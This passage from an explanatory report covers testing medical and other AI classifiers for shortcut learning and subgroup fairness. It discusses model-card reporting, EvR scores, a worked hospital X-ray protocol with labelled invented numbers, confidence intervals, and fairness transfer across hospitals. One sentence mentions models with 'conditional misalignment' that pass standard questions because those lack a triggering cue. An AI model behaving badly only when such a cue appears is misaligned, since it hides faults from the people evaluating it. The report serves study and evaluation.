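A card that reports both kinds of error for every group also shows the accuracy in every cell. For example, the share of smiling men that the detector misses is its error rate in the cell "smiling, male". A single accuracy figure for men would combine that cell with "not smiling, male". Mitchell and colleagues also ask for cards to report how often each factor occurs in the training data, but accept basic details when the data are confidential. Without those counts, a reader can't tell whether the model ever saw a given combination.

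None of these checks is compulsory. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness tests for generative models, lists results by subgroup as "recommended" in model cards. Public documents on medical products give some idea of how often developers report such results, though they are not model cards. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 also gave results for those groups, and only eight did so for race. Newer studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to report results by group.

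Regulators' documents have similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that the demographics of study patients were not reported for 95.5% of the devices it covers. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found race or ethnicity in 15.5% of the summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024. In Japan, none of the products in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) had results by age, sex or ethnicity, but three had results by scanner manufacturer. One of these three systems found 65% of lung nodules on one make of scanner and 69% on another, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient.

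### Scores for a kind of model

A developer can't calculate EvR for a finished model and add it to the model card. Dasgupta and colleagues train new networks for each condition, so the scores describe how networks with one design and training procedure learn from one kind of data. The finished model has learned from a different mix of examples and may behave differently.

The scores also require labels for both features, and these labels are often missing. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used one of the most thoroughly annotated collections of chest X-rays, but public labels for pacemakers covered only 200 of their 22,281 test images. For very large models, the obstacle is retraining. Chan and colleagues did not test what their pretrained language models had learned in their weights, because this would have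 required controlling the training data and retraining on a large scale.

The scores may be more useful earlier, when a developer is choosing a design or deciding what data to collect. They depend only on a model's outputs, so they can compare designs that work differently. They may not distinguish between similar designs, since the depth and width of the ResNets made no difference to EvR on faces. A limited search found no published deployments that used EvR, and so no record of how well it works as a check in practice.

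### A protocol for a hospital classifier

Suppose a hospital wants to train a classifier to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Bissoto and colleagues found that pacemakers were common in a group of X-rays on which their classifier for this task did badly. A pacemaker is evidence of heart disease, but it does not make a heart enlarged, so the hospital chooses it as the irrelevant feature. It then counts the X-rays in each cell. The numbers in this example are invented.

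| | No pacemaker | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Normal heart | 42,450 | 50 |

Of the X-rays with a pacemaker, 97% show an enlarged heart, so the data come close to partial exposure. The hospital reserves the 50 normal hearts with pacemakers as the test cell. It keeps 300 of the enlarged hearts with pacemakers for validation, which leaves 1,200 for training. Because the cue-conflict condition takes half of its examples from that cell, each training set can have at most 2,400 images:

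| Condition | Enlarged, no pacemaker | Enlarged, pacemaker | Normal, no pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Partial exposure | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Cue conflict | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Each patient's X-rays must all go into training, validation or testing, because a network might otherwise recognise the patient. The hospital trains 20 networks per condition, 60 in all, and discards any that do badly on validation images from the cells they trained on. It then tests the rest on the 50 reserved X-rays. Three possible outcomes are:

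| Zero-shot | Partial exposure | Cue conflict | Feature-level bias | EvR | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 86% | 50% | 0 | 0.02 | Keep the data and test the finished model |
| 88% | 62% | 30% | −0.20 | 0.26 | Change the training data |
| 56% | 54% | 50% | 0 | 0.02 | Find out why zero-shot training fails |

The first and last rows have the same two scores, but the networks in the last row are hardly better than chance at recognising a normal heart beside a pacemaker. A low EvR is reassuring only if accuracy after zero-shot training is high.

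In the middle row, pacemakers are easier for the networks to learn than heart size, and the networks score 26 points lower when pacemakers appear only with enlarged hearts. The hospital could collect more X-rays of normal hearts with pacemakers from other hospitals. Those hospitals should also supply images for the other cells, or signs of where an X-ray came from could become a new shortcut. The hospital could instead drop X-rays of enlarged hearts with pacemakers, but the classifier might then miss more of the patients who have both. It could also paste pacemakers onto X-rays, using both normal and enlarged hearts so that signs of editing do not become a shortcut, as they could with the pasted cows and camels.

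Dasgupta and colleagues' experiments don't show which change works best, so the hospital would have to train a full classifier on each candidate dataset and compare its accuracy in all four cells. It should also treat small differences with caution, because an EvR of 0.02 corresponds to one X-ray out of 50. Training more networks evens out the variation between runs but doesn't make the 50 patients more representative.

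### Accuracy by cell and its uncertainty

The same problem affects the simplest check on a finished model, which is to measure its accuracy in each cell. Suppose that the classifier labels 45 of the 50 X-rays correctly. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion is the Wilson interval,

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed accuracy, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96. With *p* at 0.9 and *n* at 50, this is (0.938 ± 0.092)/1.077, or 78.6% to 95.7%. The classifier might therefore be wrong about one such patient in five, or fewer than one in twenty. Even a perfect score on 50 cases would have a lower limit of only 92.9%.

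Walston and colleagues use the same formula to estimate how many patients a study needs. To measure a sensitivity (the share of ill patients that a model detects) of about 90% to within five percentage points, a study needs 139 ill patients in each group. If 10% of the population has tuberculosis, a study comparing men and women needs about 2,800 patients. Walston and colleagues judge that 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined may be too small.

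The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but medical images often aren't. The chest CT collection that Ibrahim and colleagues used has 168,694 slices from only 1,718 patients, an average of about 98 each. An interval based on the number of slices would be far too narrow.

When a study gives no results by group, a good overall figure rules out very little. If a product detects 84% of ill patients and women are 47% of those patients, its sensitivity for women could be as low as

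1 − (1 − 0.84)/0.47 = 0.66.

This is the worst case, in which all the missed patients are women. For a group that makes up 14% of the ill patients, the worst case is zero. Walston and colleagues calculate this from each group's share of all patients, which is correct only if the disease is equally common in every group.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to make up for small cells with synthetic test images. On two measures of performance, the ranking of the ten groups of patients was exactly the same with these images as with a large real test set. They recommend the images only for ranking groups, not for estimating how accurate a model is in each one. This test of the synthetic images was also easier than it would be at a new hospital, because they drew the large test set from a pool that included the scans they had used to train the image generator.

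### Inputs that differ only in the irrelevant feature

Accuracy by cell doesn't show why a model does badly. Patients with pacemakers may be older or more severely ill than other patients, and either difference could cause the errors. A paired test avoids this problem by changing only the irrelevant feature in an input.

Mitchell and colleagues include a test of this kind in their sample model card for Perspective API's toxicity classifier, which scores online comments. The test inserts different identity terms into the same template sentences. The first version of the classifier performed poorly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth performed more evenly across terms. Mitchell and colleagues caution that the templates cover only a small set of very specific comments.

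The hospital could paste a pacemaker into 500 X-rays of normal hearts and compare the classifier's predictions before and after. Suppose that 65 predictions change from "normal" to "enlarged" and five change the other way. The pasted pacemaker has changed the prediction for 14% of the X-rays. The hospital needs no images from the rare cell for this test, since it compares each X-ray with its own edited copy.

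However, the classifier might be reacting to traces of the editing, or might not recognise a pasted pacemaker. Pasting a patch of ordinary tissue in the same place would help to check whether it reacts to the editing. A classifier that gave every X-ray the same answer would also pass the pacemaker test, so the result is only meaningful alongside accuracy by cell.

Some features are impossible to change in isolation. Bissoto and colleagues note that X-rays taken from front to back magnify the outline of the heart. Converting such an image to a back-to-front view would therefore change the heart's apparent size, which is the core feature.

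### Partial exposure inside a prompt

If a finished model accepts labelled examples in its prompt, a developer can run the partial-exposure test without retraining. Suppose that a clinic gives a language model some examples of patients' messages and asks it to sort new ones into urgent and routine. How a message arrived should make no difference. The clinic could use these prompts:

| Prompt | Urgent, email | Routine, email | Routine, app | Question |
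|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4 | 4 | 0 | Urgent, app |
| Partial exposure | 4 | 2 | 2 | Urgent, app |

After repeating this with many messages, the clinic can subtract the second accuracy from the first to get an EvR for this use of the model. In their experiments on artificial objects, Chan and colleagues also balanced the labels by repeating one combination, but they got the same pattern without the repetition. In their language-model experiments, the model sometimes gave answers that matched neither label, and they counted these too. The clinic should do the same, because such an answer could leave a message unsorted.

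This test covers only how a model uses examples in a prompt. Chan and colleagues found that small transformers generalised differently from information in their weights than from information in the prompt, so a good result is only weak evidence about what the model learned in training. The test can't be used on an ordinary X-ray classifier, which doesn't accept such examples.

### Features nobody thought to label

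Someone has to name the irrelevant feature before using any of these tests. The models with conditional misalignment did well on standard questions because those questions lacked the cue. A hospital that tests whether its model relies on pacemakers could likewise miss a shortcut based on chest drains.

In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) study a method that minimises the error in the worst known group, in cases where developers know about only some of the groups. They prove that there is always at least one group for which, if it is left off the list, either ordinary training was already among the best solutions for the remaining groups, or one of the method's best solutions is worse for the omitted group than ordinary training. The proof does not imply that every omitted group suffers, but good results for the known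 groups do not guarantee good results for the others.

Bissoto and colleagues looked for unknown groups by clustering X-rays, using representations from CLIP and their classifier's predictions, and got 15 groups. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded details such as sex, age and the angle of the X-ray. They conclude that clustering exposes larger differences than ordinary subgroup analysis.

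The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the X-rays were grouped partly by the predictions being evaluated. The worst group consists almost entirely of X-rays that the classifier labelled "enlarged", so its 61% accuracy is roughly the share of those predictions that were right. The next two groups, at 76% and 77%, also had unusually many "enlarged" predictions. Without these three groups, accuracy ranges from 83% to 92%, a narrower range than for the recorded details.

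Clustering can still suggest features to examine. The group at 76% contained many pacemakers, which the original labels did not record. When Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on ill and healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on X-rays with pacemakers. They had labels for too few images to be confident about such a small gain.

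In another experiment, Bissoto and colleagues added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, and each mark appeared more often when the patient had the disease. They trained a classifier on these X-rays and tested it on others where neither mark was related to the disease. An analysis that accounted for only one mark found some loss of accuracy but missed the much larger differences that the other mark caused. Clustering separated all four combinations of the two marks, but the researchers had deliberately made the marks easy for a model to use.

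*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) starts from the model's mistakes instead. It takes examples from different classes to which the model gives the same label, and searches for a shared part of their representations that is enough to produce that label. If the classifier labels both landbirds and waterbirds on lakes "waterbird", the shared part may represent water. The method needs no group labels, but it returns a set of directions in the representation, and a person would still have to work out what they mean. It also depends on finding mistakes in data that the model has not seen, so it would miss this shortcut if those data had no landbirds on water.

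### Whether fairness carries over to other hospitals

Even a thorough check applies only to the data the developer ran it on. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models that treat patient groups equally at one hospital still do so elsewhere (*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, 2024). They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, sex, race, or sex and race together) and six training methods, with 12 settings for each combination and three runs of each setting. They then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

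The fairness gap for a disease is the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients that a model misses. Models trained in the ordinary way to detect an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. On the Boston data, methods designed to remove shortcuts could close this gap with little loss of overall performance.

The improvement did not reliably carry over. For each of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the models' gaps in Boston correlated with their gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three. The correlations ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, to −0.50, for collapsed lungs with patients grouped by both sex and race. Overall performance carried over well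 in every combination.

Yang and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from California to recognise patients with no disease. On the California data, it wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and only 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Testing more patients from the California hospital could not have revealed this gap.

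They also found that when only the Boston data are available, choosing the model whose representations contained the least information about the patient's group worked better, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. They measured this information by freezing each model and training a simple classifier to predict the group from its representations. Among the training methods, one that removes this information had the smallest average fairness gaps outside Boston.

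The size of this advantage is more informative than its reported significance. The comparison covers 42 combinations of dataset, task and patient grouping, but the p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ is far smaller than a rank test on two sets of 42 results could produce. Yang and colleagues seem to have applied the test to 1,000 resampled averages, in which case drawing more samples would be enough to shrink the p-value. The evidence on race is also more limited than the number of datasets suggests, since only one of the five outside datasets recorded race.

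In recognising patients with no disease, models with more equal error rates across groups differed more between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched the true frequencies. A hospital that uses those probabilities to decide whom to examine first might prefer a different model than a hospital that uses only the yes-or-no answer would.

Later work describes the same practical problem but does not repeat this experiment. A 2026 review, *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, reports that models trained at a single centre often rely on site-specific features, such as scanner type, and then perform badly elsewhere. None of the package inserts examined in the Japanese review gave results for individual hospitals. A hospital that buys such a product would have to measure accuracy by cell on its own patients, and its rarest cells may well have fewer than 50 cases.
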